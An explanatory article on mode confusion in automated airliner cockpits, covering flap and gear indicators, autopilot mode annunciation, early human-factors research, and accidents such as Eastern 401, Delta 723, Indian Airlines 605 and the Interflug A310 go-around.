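# Mode confusion and situation awareness in automated cockpits: what pilots learn from their displays and where that knowledge fails

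## What the cockpit displays show and what the automation does

Mode confusion occurs when a pilot is wrong about which mode an aircraft's automation is in or how it will behave in that mode. A mode is a state of the automation that determines what it controls, what target it aims for, and how it responds to a given pilot input. Airline crews leave most of the steering to autopilots, and they can directly see little of what they need to know about. The flaps are far behind them, the wheels are beneath the floor, and the modes exist only in software. Pilots learn about all these mostly from levers, lights, gauges and short text labels, and their knowledge can be missing or false. Researchers treat such knowledge as part of situation awareness, which the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley defined as perceiving the relevant elements, understanding their meaning and projecting their near future.

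### Flaps, slats and landing gear

Configuration is the physical set-up of an aircraft for a phase of flight, chiefly the positions of its flaps, slats and landing gear. A wing shaped for fast cruise gives too little lift at takeoff and landing speeds, so pilots lower the flaps, which are panels on the wing's rear edge, to add lift. According to the *Airplane Flying Handbook*, a training text from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), flaps work mainly by increasing the wing's camber, the curvature of its cross-section. The type most common on larger airplanes also slides backward, which adds wing area. The first 15 degrees or so of deflection add mostly lift; beyond that, drag grows quickly. Pilots therefore take off with a small flap setting, because drag would weaken the climb, and usually land with a larger one, because drag lets them descend steeply without gaining speed. Slats,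 which are panels on the wing's front edge, let the wing meet the air at a steeper angle before it stalls, meaning that the airflow breaks away and the wing loses much of its lift. The landing gear folds away after takeoff and has to be down and locked before touchdown.

For each of these items, a pilot has to distinguish between the lever, the indicator and the part itself. AviationHunt's *B737 Flap Lever and Position Indicator* explains that the Boeing 737's flap lever positions a control valve, which directs hydraulic pressure to a drive unit. The lever therefore shows only what the pilot commanded. The flaps take time to reach that position, and a jam or a loss of pressure can stop them on the way. The gauge shows a separate sensor reading for each wing, so a difference between the two indicates that the flaps have stopped unevenly, which can roll the aircraft. The US Code of Federal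 Regulations' *§ 25.701 Flap and slat interconnection* (2010) requires manufacturers to synchronize the two sides, mechanically or by an approved equivalent, unless the aircraft can fly safely with one side extended and the other retracted. A neighboring rule requires them to show pilots the takeoff, en route, approach and landing positions.

Landing gear displays commonly have one green light for each unit, typically the nose gear, the left main gear and the right main gear. The FAA's *Transport Airplane Landing Gear Retracting Mechanism* (2011) recommends that a green light come on only when its unit is secured for landing, and that a separate alert stay lit whenever the gear and its doors are secured neither down nor up. So when a pilot moves the gear lever down, the alert should come on, each green light should come on as its unit locks, and the alert should then go out.

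Each lamp depends on a switch. According to the flight-training site CFI Notebook, dirty switches can cause a false "safe" light, so a green lamp can shine for a leg that has not locked. A leg can also be down and locked while its bulb has burned out. Designers guard against these errors partly by using separate switches and lights. In the aircraft that the US Army manual *TM 55-1510-221-10* covers, one set of switches works the three green lights and an independent set works two red bulbs inside the gear handle. The crew can also test the green bulbs. Designers also compare the gear's position with the lever's, and the current US rule, *§ 25.729 Retracting mechanism* in the online federal code (eCFR), requires an alert whenever the two disagree. The rule also requires a continuous or repeating sound if a crew tries to land without the gear locked down, and it forbids any shut-off that a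 pilot could use by reflex to silence it.

Before takeoff, checking that the flaps match their lever is not enough, because the lever itself may be in the wrong position. Pilots rely on a checklist to catch this error. As a backup, an alarm called the takeoff configuration warning should sound if a pilot sets takeoff thrust while the flaps or other items are wrongly positioned. Depending on the aircraft, the system detects the start of takeoff from the position of one or more throttles, from measured engine power, or from both. It then checks that the flaps and slats, the spoilers and speed brakes (panels that reduce lift and add drag), and the pitch trim are within the ranges allowed for takeoff.

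The takeoff configuration alarm means that the crew should stop, but it does not identify which item is wrong. According to SKYbrary's *Takeoff Configuration Warning Systems (TOCWS)*, it must continue until the crew corrects the configuration or abandons the takeoff. The FAA's *Takeoff Configuration Warning Systems* (1993) advises manufacturers to suppress the alarm at high speed where that is safe, since a sensor shaken loose by vibration could otherwise provoke a dangerous last-moment stop. Taxiing on one engine requires more thrust from that engine, which on some aircraft was enough to trigger unwanted alarms, and the FAA feared that crews would switch the system off or learn to ignore it. The FAA also asked for higher reliability than for most cockpit warnings, which could fail about once in a thousand flight hours. It considered that too often for this alarm because a failure to sound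 when the flaps were set wrong could be catastrophic.

### Autopilot, autothrottle and the panel that directs them

CASA's *Safety behaviours* (2019), a booklet from Australia's aviation regulator, defines automation as any automated guidance or control that can alter the aircraft's flight path or energy state. The autopilot moves the control surfaces. The flight director computes steering commands and displays them, usually as bars on the primary flight display, for the pilot to follow by hand. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine thrust. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) groups these three as the flight guidance system. The flight management system is a separate computer that stores the planned route and sends them lateral and vertical steering commands.

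Pilots direct the automation from the mode control panel below the windshield (called the flight control unit on Airbus aircraft). Its buttons select modes and its knobs set targets for speed, heading, altitude and vertical speed. In heading select mode, the aircraft steers to the number set on the heading knob. In lateral navigation mode (LNAV), it follows the route in the flight management system, and the heading knob has no effect. Similarly, in vertical navigation mode (VNAV), it follows the planned climb and descent profile.

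Much of what the vertical modes do follows from the fact that a pilot can hold a given airspeed with either the engines or the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. In vertical speed mode, the elevators hold the chosen rate of climb, say 1,500 feet per minute, and the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold the airspeed. In flight level change mode, the autothrottle sets a fixed climb thrust and the elevators hold the airspeed, so the rate of climb depends on the spare thrust. If the autothrottle and elevators were both controlling to the same speed target, their corrections would conflict, and the FAA advises manufacturers to make that combination impossible to select.

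A button on the panel, like a gear lever, records a request. The aircraft may not yet be in the requested mode, or may have since left it. The eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* therefore requires an indication of the current mode, including any armed modes, transitions and reversions, and does not allow the position of a selector switch to serve as that indication. On a modern airliner the indication is the flight mode annunciator, a line of short labels for thrust, lateral and vertical modes, usually across the top of the primary flight display. SKYbrary's *Flight Mode Annunciator (FMA)* (2024) notes that instructors teach pilots to look there after every button press.

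An active mode is in control now. An armed mode, selected by the crew or the system, will take control only when a stated condition is met. The two should differ in color and position on the display. In Garmin's *Flight Director Modes*, a manual for the company's own equipment, active modes are green and armed modes are white. When an armed mode takes over, its label moves into the active field and stays highlighted for ten seconds.

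### A climb and an instrument approach

Mode labels vary between aircraft. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reproduces a generic set that NASA's Langley Research Center drew up for its research: HDG for heading select, ALT for altitude hold, FLC for flight level change, ALTS for altitude select, and LAPPR and VAPPR for the lateral and vertical parts of an approach.

Suppose an airliner with these labels is level at 2,000 feet on an assigned heading, with the autothrottle holding 210 knots. The controller clears it to 4,000 feet. The pilot flying, who controls the flight path, turns the altitude knob to 4,000 and presses FLC. The pilot monitoring, who checks that path and handles supporting tasks, should see a green FLC replace ALT. The autothrottle moves to climb thrust, and the elevators take over holding 210 knots by raising the nose. A white ALTS shows that the system will capture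 4,000 feet. The FAA does not require that white label on aircraft where altitude capture is always armed, so the crew may not see one.

Some way below 4,000 feet, the computed path meets the criteria for capture. ALTS turns green, FLC disappears and the nose starts to come down. The elevators are now levelling the aircraft off and can no longer control its airspeed, so the autothrottle goes back to speed mode. When the aircraft is level, ALT replaces ALTS.

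The controller then gives a heading that will cross the localizer, the radio beam that marks the runway's centerline, and clears the crew for the approach. The pilot flying presses the approach button. At first the aircraft flies as before, because the approach modes are armed but not yet active. Near the localizer, LAPPR becomes active and the aircraft turns to follow the beam, still at 4,000 feet. When the aircraft meets the glideslope, a second beam that marks the descent path, VAPPR becomes active and it begins to descend.

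| What triggers the change | Autothrottle | Lateral mode (green) | Vertical mode (green) | Armed (white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, level at 2,000 feet | Speed | HDG | ALT | none |
| Pilot sets 4,000 feet and presses FLC | Climb thrust | HDG | FLC | ALTS |
| Path meets the capture criteria | Speed | HDG | ALTS | none |
| Aircraft is level at 4,000 feet | Speed | HDG | ALT | none |
| Pilot presses the approach button | Speed | HDG | ALT | LAPPR, VAPPR |
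| Aircraft reaches the localizer | Speed | LAPPR | ALT | VAPPR |
| Aircraft reaches the glideslope | Speed | LAPPR | VAPPR | none |

The pilot pressed a button for two of these six changes. The other four are indirect mode changes, which a target, a sensor value or a protection limit triggered without a pilot command at that moment. All four were foreseeable in this flight, and a crew that read the white labels had notice of most of them. Rosenkrans quoted a 2004 report by Boeing researchers, who found that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of annunciator changes even though a temporary green box highlights each one. The researchers also said that a typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes.

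Some indirect changes, such as reversions, come with no white label beforehand. A reversion is an automatic change back to an earlier or default mode, often because the system can no longer do what the pilot selected. If Garmin's flight director loses the navigation data it needs, it reverts to holding the present bank, and a flashing amber label marks the loss. Victor Riley, a human-factors consultant, wrote in Aviation Today that on some aircraft, losing the landing beam during an approach can put the autopilot into vertical speed mode at the existing rate of descent. The designers chose this so that the aircraft would be in the right place if the signal came back. If it doesn't, the aircraft keeps descending at that rate until somebody intervenes.

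### Why the same control does different things

The altitude knob illustrates the difficulty. During the climb, the number in its window is the altitude at which the aircraft will level off. Once the aircraft is on the glideslope, that number no longer limits the descent, and crews commonly set it to the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing. If they abandon the landing with the window still set at or below the aircraft's current altitude, the FAA expects the go-around mode to engage anyway and keep the aircraft climbing until the crew selects another vertical mode or sets a higher altitude.

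When a pilot first engages heading select, the aircraft should turn the shorter way to the selected heading. After that, it has to turn in the direction the pilot turns the knob, even if that is the longer way.

Altitude capture lasts only seconds but has caused a good deal of trouble. Riley recounted that McDonnell Douglas MD-80 pilots who wanted a gentler level-off would adjust the vertical speed as they neared the selected altitude. That correction is harmless in most other phases, but during capture it switched the autopilot to vertical speed mode, which had no altitude target on that aircraft, and the selected altitude disappeared from the window. The aircraft then flew through its assigned altitude, which happened a number of times when the type was new. The logic was defensible on paper, since a mode that holds a constant rate of climb does not need a target altitude. The FAA now advises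 that changing the vertical speed should not prevent capture, and that capture should be displayed as a separate mode because pilot inputs can have different effects during it.

Some controls on the Airbus A320 change function with the mode, and the change is not tied to a passing phase. One knob on the flight control unit sets either a vertical speed or a flight-path angle, depending on the mode. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a three-degree descent loses about 740 feet per minute, so a descent at 3,000 feet per minute is roughly four times as steep. The position of a thrust lever selects the autothrust mode when autothrust is engaged and commands thrust directly, like an ordinary throttle, when it is off.

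### Mode error, mode confusion, mode awareness and automation surprise

A mode error is an action that suits one mode but is taken while the system is in another. Riley gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player but turns off the television, because the remote was in television mode. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode is active or how a mode behaves. The two often occur together, but a pilot who understands the mode can still reach for the wrong knob out of habit, and a confused pilot may not touch anything.

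Rosenkrans collected several reports, including one that a Boeing 737 captain sent to NASA's confidential reporting system in December 2007. It describes a case of confusion without any mode error. The aircraft was climbing in a turn towards an assigned heading of 325 degrees when it hit another aircraft's wake. The roll mode changed from heading select to control wheel steering, which lets the pilot steer through the autopilot with the control wheel. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft turned about 70 degrees past the heading before a controller spoke up.

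In February 2007, the first officer of a Boeing 757 set 6,100 feet and chose flight level change for a descent on which the aircraft had to cross a certain point no lower than 10,000 feet. That mode descends towards the selected altitude and does not apply crossing limits stored in the flight management system. The aircraft was down to about 9,400 feet, slightly short of the point, when the captain told the first officer to pull up. If the first officer had expected the mode to apply the limit, this was a case of mode confusion in which the pilot identified the mode correctly but misunderstood its behavior.

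Mode awareness means knowing the current mode, what it does and what it will do next. Both crews lacked some part of this knowledge. A pilot who reads the green label learns only which mode is current. An automation surprise is an event in which the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. It need not involve modes, since a failed sensor can also cause one. For a confused crew, the surprise is often the first sign that anything is wrong, and it may come late. The 737 pilots learned of their mode change from the controller.

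## Levers, lamps and simple autopilots, 1943 to 1973

Pilots held false beliefs about their aircraft decades before flight software existed, and one of the best-known early cases involved only two switches.

### Shape-coded knobs

During the Second World War, the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis worked at the US Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field, Ohio. According to a profile from the Association for Psychological Science, an alarming number of B-17 bombers were crashing on landing. Chapanis noticed that the B-17's flaps and landing gear had identical switches, side by side. A pilot trying to raise the flaps after touchdown could raise the wheels instead. The pilot knew the gear was down before reaching for the switch, but then wrongly believed that the flaps were moving and the gear was staying down.

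According to UX Magazine's *Pilot Error Chapanis and the Shape of Things to Come*, Chapanis could not move the controls apart on existing aircraft because of manufacturing constraints, so he gave them different shapes. A Wikipedia passage quoted in an online forum thread, *Product ergonomics*, describes a wheel on the end of the gear control and a triangle on the end of the flap control, which pilots could tell apart by touch alone. According to the passage, nobody mistakenly raised the gear on the ground in that type of aircraft again, but it gives no accident counts.

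There is also some doubt about which aircraft was involved. In another thread, *B-17 crashes due to confusing controls*, an enthusiast argued that B-17s had been free of the problem for more than two years by 1943. The B-25, whose gear and flap levers were next to each other on the center console, seemed a more likely candidate. Neither thread is strong evidence. The remedy, however, is still used in conventional airplanes, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022).

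### The errors that pilots reported in 1947

Two more psychologists, Paul Fitts and Walter Grether, came to Wright Field in July 1945 to set up a psychology branch. Fitts explained in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (1947) that engineers had wanted to suit equipment to its users but lacked the data, while psychologists had concentrated on selecting and training people for existing equipment. The volume includes three experiments on coding control knobs and a study of how well people distinguish shapes by touch.

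Fitts and his colleague Richard Jones also collected accounts of pilots' mistakes. One study covered 460 errors in operating controls, which The Mobility Forum says they gathered through interviews and written reports. The other, the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), covered 270 errors in reading instruments and understanding signals. Fitts, Jones and three other interviewers questioned 50 pilots individually, recording them on magnetic wire, and another 50 in groups of five to ten. They also distributed a printed form, and 187 of the 524 that came back described a usable instrument error. Every account was anonymous and had to come from the pilot who made the error or from an eyewitness. The researchers sorted the 270 accounts into nine categories.

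| Category | Errors | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments whose pointers turn more than once | 48 | 18% | Misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet |
| Reversals | 47 | 17% | Taking a left bank for a right one |
| Signals | 37 | 14% | Confusing the heater and landing gear warning lights |
| Legibility | 37 | 14% | Dirt, poor lighting or an awkward viewing angle |
| Substitution | 36 | 13% | Reading the wrong gauge, or the wrong engine's pointer |
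| Inoperative instruments | 25 | 9% | Trusting a landing gear indicator that had failed |
| Scales | 15 | 6% | Reading an "8" on the compass as 8 degrees instead of 80 |
| Illusions | 14 | 5% | Believing bodily sensations over the instruments |
| Forgetting | 11 | 4% | Not checking a fuel gauge before takeoff |

The altimeter was the worst instrument, and 36 pilots described an error of exactly 1,000 feet. It had three pointers on one dial, for hundreds, thousands and tens of thousands of feet, and the pilot had to combine them. Pilots who misread it usually thought they were higher than they were. In one account, a B-29 pilot practicing night landings flew the whole circuit 1,000 feet too low and struck the ground short of the runway with the wheels down. The aircraft bounced, and the pilot kept it flying and landed safely.

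Several of the signal errors concerned configuration. In six cases, someone mistook the movement of a pilot's hand towards a control for the signal to retract the landing gear. In five others, someone mistook one hand signal for another, such as "raise flaps" for "retract landing gear".

First pilots made 125 of the errors and cadets 48, so inexperience was not the whole explanation. The shares are less informative about how often each error happened, because they count only what pilots noticed, remembered and chose to report. Pilots had reported proportionally fewer instrument errors than control errors, and Fitts and Jones recognized that this could mean either that pilots misread instruments less often or that such errors often go unnoticed. The second explanation is plausible, because a pilot who retracts the gear on the runway finds out at once, whereas one who misreads an altimeter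 on a clear day may never know.

Fitts and Jones also began by assuming that many so-called pilot errors were really due to instrument design. The study's accounts illustrate that view but cannot prove it, because the study did not compare the instruments with better ones. Fitts and Jones therefore asked for experiments on new displays, better warnings and ways to show that an instrument had failed. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied their categories of control and instrument errors to flying, driving and computer use, and found that the instrument categories generalized less well.

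### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of December 29, 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was approaching Miami from New York with 163 passengers and 13 crew. The aircraft was a Lockheed L-1011 that Eastern had received four months earlier. The following account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

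When the crew lowered the landing gear, the green light for the nose gear stayed dark. The captain raised and lowered the gear again, but the light did not come on. Either the leg had not locked or the lamp had failed, and the crew could not tell which from the light alone. Logicians later formalized what a pilot can know from such a lamp. The crew broke off the approach at 11:34 p.m. and climbed to 2,000 feet. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The first officer then removed the lamp's lens assembly, which jammed when he tried to put it back.

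The crew could also check the nose gear visually. Two rods on its linkage line up when the gear is properly extended, and someone in the electronics bay below the cockpit could look at them through an optical sight. At night this took two people, because the switch for the wheel-well light was on one of the captain's panels and the person at the sight had to pull a knob to uncover the sight's far end. The captain twice sent the second officer down to look. Shortly after 11:41, the second officer came back and said it was pitch dark. The NTSB could not establish whether the captain had tried the switch or whether the second officer had worked the knob properly. The crew seemed to think the light came on whenever the gear was down. After the crash, investigators found the sight and the light assembly in working order.

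By then the aircraft was well below 2,000 feet. A pilot could release the L-1011 autopilot's altitude hold mode just by pushing or pulling on the control wheel with a force of 15 or 20 pounds. The autopilot then stayed on but reverted to control wheel steering in pitch. In this mode it no longer held the altitude, only a constant nose angle, which light pressure on the wheel could change. The Boeing 737 crew of 2007 ended up in the same kind of mode in roll.

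At 11:37, about when the captain was sending the second officer below, the flight recorder registered a slight downward acceleration. The NTSB thought the captain might have released altitude hold by pressing on the wheel as he turned to talk. The aircraft lost 100 feet, and a small pitch-up corrected the descent about 30 seconds later. The autopilot's engagement lever would have stayed where it was, and no disconnect warning would have appeared. When altitude hold released, a light on the glareshield normally went out and the label ALT disappeared from both pilots' annunciator panels.

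Even those signs could have been wrong on this aircraft. The computer for autopilot A released altitude hold at 15 pounds and the one for autopilot B at 20. If A was flying and the captain pressed with a force between the two, his ALT label would have gone out, but the first officer's label and the glareshield light would have stayed lit, falsely indicating that the autopilot was holding altitude. The NTSB concluded that the mismatch was not critical because it believed that B was engaged, in which case both panels would have been correct. It based that belief on testimony about what first officers generally did. The recorder could not show which autopilot was on.

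About 160 seconds before impact, somebody began to reduce thrust. The NTSB ruled out the autothrottle, partly because a single servo drove all three throttles together and the recorded reductions were uneven. It considered that a pilot might have bumped the throttles, but thought it more likely that one or both pilots had pulled them back to slow down. With altitude hold on, that would have been correct, since the autopilot would have raised the nose to stay at 2,000 feet and the speed would have fallen. But the autopilot was holding the nose angle instead, so reducing thrust made the aircraft descend. If the NTSB was right about the throttles, this was a mode error in the strict sense. The autopilot was still steering to the headings the crew selected, which may have made it easier for them to believe that it was also holding altitude.

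At 11:40:38 a half-second chime sounded in the cockpit because the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned it or corrected the descent. An amber light should have kept flashing after the chime, but on Eastern's aircraft it did not operate below 2,500 feet. A minute later, the Miami controller saw a reading of 900 feet on the radar display and asked how things were coming along. False readings sometimes lasted up to three sweeps, and the crew answered normally, so the controller turned to five other flights.

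Seven seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The aircraft struck the Everglades in a left turn, descending at about 3,000 feet per minute. The crash killed 94 passengers and 5 crew members, and two survivors died of their injuries more than a week later.

### Whether a burnt-out bulb caused the crash

Both bulbs in Flight 401's nose gear lamp had burned out, though popular summaries often blame the crash on a single bulb. The NTSB found no other fault in the aircraft's systems, which implies that the nose gear was down and locked all along. With one working bulb, the crew would probably have landed a few minutes later, so the lamp failure was one of the causes of the crash.

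But the burned-out bulbs explain only why the aircraft was at 2,000 feet with a puzzled crew. They had no effect on altitude hold or the throttles. The crew also had no need to hurry, since the aircraft had left New York with 85,000 pounds of fuel and a planned burn of 42,000. They knew they were unsure of the gear's position and sensibly climbed away to check it. But they did not doubt their altitude, although any altimeter in the cockpit could have shown them their mistake.

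The autopilot changed mode, which is harder to notice than a disconnection, but it never disconnected during the descent. The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011* incorrectly gives disconnection as the explanation in its later summary, which also lists a death toll of 112.

The NTSB said the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes and to detect the descent in time, and that the gear indication had distracted them. It also found that the captain had not made sure somebody was watching the flight path. It was more sympathetic about control wheel steering. The crew did not know how little force would change the aircraft's attitude in that mode, and neither did other pilots. Eastern's procedures required them to fly in the other autopilot modes, so they had little chance to learn.

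The NTSB's recommendations dealt mostly with the gear check and the altitude alert. It asked the FAA to require a switch for the wheel-well light beside the optical sight, a placard explaining how to use the system, and an amber altitude alert light that also flashed below 2,500 feet. It also wanted procedures for controllers to help crews when the controllers saw a marked altitude deviation, and urged the FAA to speed up a rule on ground proximity warnings. None of these proposals changed how altitude hold released or how the cockpit showed the release.

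### Delta Air Lines Flight 723

Seven months later, a crew lost track of its height while struggling with its flight director. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, Delta Air Lines, Inc., Douglas DC-9-31, N975NE* (1974) describes an instrument approach to Boston on July 31, 1973, in thickening fog. The controller, busy with a possible conflict between two other aircraft, turned the DC-9 towards the localizer at 45 degrees, although the limit was 30. The captain had to ask before the controller cleared the aircraft for the approach. It passed the outer marker, a radio beacon about five miles from the runway, more than 200 feet above the glideslope and at 206 knots, 46 above the company's maximum.

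The flight director had one bar for roll and one for pitch, and a rotary switch selected the mode. In the usual mode for such an approach, the flight director could capture the glideslope only from below. When the aircraft was above the glideslope, the pitch bar stayed out of view, and the crew had to turn the switch one position clockwise to approach mode to get pitch guidance. One position further was go-around mode, which commanded wings level and nose up and ignored the localizer. Investigators found the switch in go-around, although the voice recording contained no sign that the crew had meant to abandon the landing.

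Both pilots had come to Delta through its merger with Northeast Airlines. Northeast's DC-9s had a different flight director, on which the last clockwise switch position was approach mode, but on Delta's replacement that position was go-around. Northeast's system also had a panel that displayed the mode, but the replacement did not. A pilot who turned the switch all the way clockwise by habit, without looking, would have selected go-around instead of approach, with no panel displaying the mode.

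In a simulator, the NTSB found a second way to make the same error. If the pilot turned the switch slightly past approach, the system went into go-around and stayed there even if the pilot moved the switch back. A pilot who then looked at the switch would have seen the wrong mode. That sequence does not fit the wreckage, in which the switch was still at go-around.

In at least five simulated approaches, investigators secretly changed the mode to go-around. The pilots soon noticed that the pitch bar commanded a climb. The roll bar was more misleading because it stayed centered as long as the wings were level, even as the aircraft drifted away from the localizer. Pilots who followed it went well off course, and only a separate instrument showed their actual position relative to the beams. Flight 723 also drifted left of the localizer. About a minute before impact, the first officer remarked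 on the command bar, and the captain agreed that it wasn't showing much. With 25 seconds left, the captain told the first officer to use the raw position data instead, adding, "I don't trust that thing."

By then the aircraft was passing through 400 feet. Neither pilot made the required altitude calls, and they descended through the decision height of 216 feet, where they should have climbed away unless they could see the runway. The DC-9 hit a seawall about 3,000 feet short of the landing threshold. All but one of the 89 people on board died that day, and the last survivor died in December.

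Mode confusion is a likely but unproven explanation. The NTSB could not determine conclusively whether the flight director had worked properly. Crews and mechanics had logged 49 problems with the aircraft's radio and flight instruments since April, and mechanics had replaced the flight director's computer six times. Tests found nothing wrong with any of the six. Some of those complaints may have come from pilots who had selected go-around without realizing it, but the records are inconclusive.

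The NTSB blamed the crew's failure to monitor altitude and to recognize that they had passed decision height, on an approach that was too high and too fast from the start. It named their preoccupation with the flight director as a contributing factor and said that nonstandard air traffic control was partly responsible for the aircraft's poor position. It asked the FAA to consider restricting the modified DC-9s. The FAA declined, reasoning that other instruments would alert crews to any misinformation, although Flight 723's crew had turned to those instruments too late.

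The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s)* (1974) asked for a switch that pilots could not turn to go-around by accident. It also asked that every flight director come with a panel that electronically displayed the mode in use, whatever the position of the switch. The FAA replied that it was studying both proposals. Its current rule for flight guidance systems matches the second.

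## Computerized cockpits and the first mode accidents, 1980 to 1994

The crew of Delta Flight 723 selected flight director modes with one switch. Ten years later, airlines were flying aircraft whose computers managed the whole route and changed modes by themselves. The Boeing 767 entered service in 1982, and the Boeing 757 and Airbus A310 followed in 1983. Their flight management systems calculated climbs, descents and speeds to save fuel. Screens replaced many of the dials, so pilots called the new flight deck a "glass cockpit". One screen showed the aircraft's position on a moving map, whereas crews previously had to work out their position from radio pointers. Others showed the engine readings and warnings that a flight engineer used to watch.

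According to FlightGlobal, the automation was meant to reduce workload, make flying more accurate and allow wide-bodied airliners to operate without a flight engineer for the first time. The map made it much easier for pilots to see where they were, but the mode still appeared only as a few abbreviations, and pilots now had more modes to learn.

### Early warnings

In *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center argued that engineers now had to ask whether they should automate a function, rather than whether they could. They doubted that giving a task to a machine always made the whole system safer, and thought cockpit automation might already have passed its optimum point. Inertial navigation, which tracks position by measuring the aircraft's own movements, was more accurate than manual navigation but brought new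 errors. Crews sometimes typed in wrong data or moved the aircraft while the system was still aligning itself.

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a more general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly about industrial plants. She held that automation could expand the problems with human operators instead of eliminating them. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but designers also make mistakes, which operators then have to deal with. Designers also leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Otherwise, operators mostly monitor the system and take over when it fails.

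Bainbridge thought automation made both jobs harder. Manual skills fade without practice, yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Operators also need to understand the process, which they learn by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge suspected that early automated plants were relying on people who had learned under manual control, and that their successors would know less. An operator also needs a current picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, some operators arrived a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what was happening, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.

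Laboratory research had found that people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, or from more data, the person cannot check each one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

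The paper was short and reported no experiment, and not all of its examples apply to flying. Airline pilots still took off and often landed by hand, so they got more manual practice than many plant operators. The point about understanding applies better, because a pilot who seldom uses a mode gets little feedback on how it behaves. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to training and procedures, which often treat human variability as a liability even though they depend on people adapting.

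Wiener's *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) describes a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots compared the 757 with the aircraft they had flown before and answered questions about training, errors, workload and their attitudes to automation. They were generally enthusiastic, but had mixed feelings about how automation affected workload, errors and their ability to manage the flight. More than half of those who answered the questionnaire agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them.

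Like the errors that Fitts and Jones collected, these answers covered only what pilots had noticed. Nadine Sarter and David Woods later used simulators to look for misunderstandings that pilots had not noticed. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener wrote that the new cockpits required less physical work but more planning and monitoring, and created opportunities for new and more serious errors. He acknowledged that the equipment was highly reliable and worked as advertised. In the four events below, investigators mostly found that the automation had worked as designed.

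### Indian Airlines Flight 605

On February 14, 1990, an Indian Airlines Airbus A320 was making a visual approach to Bangalore with 146 people on board. Captain Fernandez was flying while a check captain supervised from the right-hand seat. They intended to fly a normal final approach, with the autothrust holding the approach speed.

The aircraft was in open descent mode, a counterpart of flight level change that holds the engines at idle. With the autopilot off, Fernandez was controlling the elevators, and therefore the airspeed. If he raised the nose to reduce the rate of descent, the aircraft would slow down and the autothrust would not add power.

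Investigators could not be certain why this mode was active so late in the approach. The most probable explanation was that the check captain meant to select a vertical speed of 700 feet per minute but turned the neighboring altitude knob to 700 feet. Bangalore's runway was about 2,900 feet above sea level, so the selected altitude was far below the ground.

The annunciator would have displayed idle thrust and open descent, and the check captain remarked that they were descending in that mode. The pilots then discussed switching off the flight directors. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors would have returned the autothrust to speed mode. Fernandez's was off, but according to the accident database PlaneCrashInfo, the check captain's remained on in open descent. The pilots also could not have told from the position of the thrust levers that the engines were at idle.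 According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-231*, the levers are not back-driven, meaning that they stay still while the autothrust changes engine power.

The crew knew the name of the mode but apparently did not understand that it would let the speed keep falling. They also needed to know that one flight director was enough to keep the engines at idle, and that the engines would take several seconds to respond to a demand for full power. The aircraft struck a golf course short of the runway, and 92 people died.

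The Court of Inquiry found that the pilots had failed to change from idle/open descent to speed mode. According to *Indian Airlines Flt 605 A320 VT-EPN Accident Report* (2022), the court also found that they could still have prevented the crash nine seconds before the first impact by disconnecting the autothrust and pushing the levers fully forward. Setting the go-around altitude of 6,000 feet when Fernandez asked for it would also have prevented the crash, because open descent needs a selected altitude below the aircraft and could not have continued. The court and India's Ministry of Civil Aviation, in its *Indian Airlines Accident Report* (2022), both found that nobody had reported a defect in the aircraft before the flight.

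### The Interflug A310 at Moscow

A year later, on February 11, 1991, an Interflug Airbus A310 with 109 people on board was approaching Moscow on autopilot when a controller told the crew to abandon the landing because the runway was occupied. They selected go-around mode and began to climb. The captain thought the nose was rising too steeply and pushed the control column forward, apparently believing that the autopilot was off.

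The autopilot was still engaged in go-around mode. Pushing hard enough on the column would have disconnected it on many airliners, but not on the A310 in land or go-around mode below 1,500 feet above the ground. The column moved the elevators, but the autopilot still controlled the horizontal stabilizer, the larger surface to which the elevators are attached. Pilots and autopilots adjust, or trim, the stabilizer so that they don't have to hold the elevators away from neutral. As the captain kept pushing the nose down, the autopilot kept trimming the stabilizer nose-up to get back to its climb path, which put the aircraft further out of trim.

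The mode display could show go-around mode, but not this conflict. According to an August 1994 letter from the NTSB to the FAA, the A300 and A310 had no warning that the stabilizer was moving under autopilot control. The trim wheel beside the pilots turned almost silently. When the aircraft climbed through 1,500 feet, the force on the column disconnected the autopilot, but the stabilizer stayed where it was. The crew did not know its position, and the nose pitched up twice more before they regained control.

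The NTSB described three severe pitch-ups, each ending near a stall, but other accounts report four stalls. Aviation Safety Network's user-written entry, *Incident Airbus A310-304 D-AOAC, Monday 11 February 1991*, gives a maximum pitch of 88 degrees and a minimum speed of 30 knots. The aircraft landed safely and nobody was injured.

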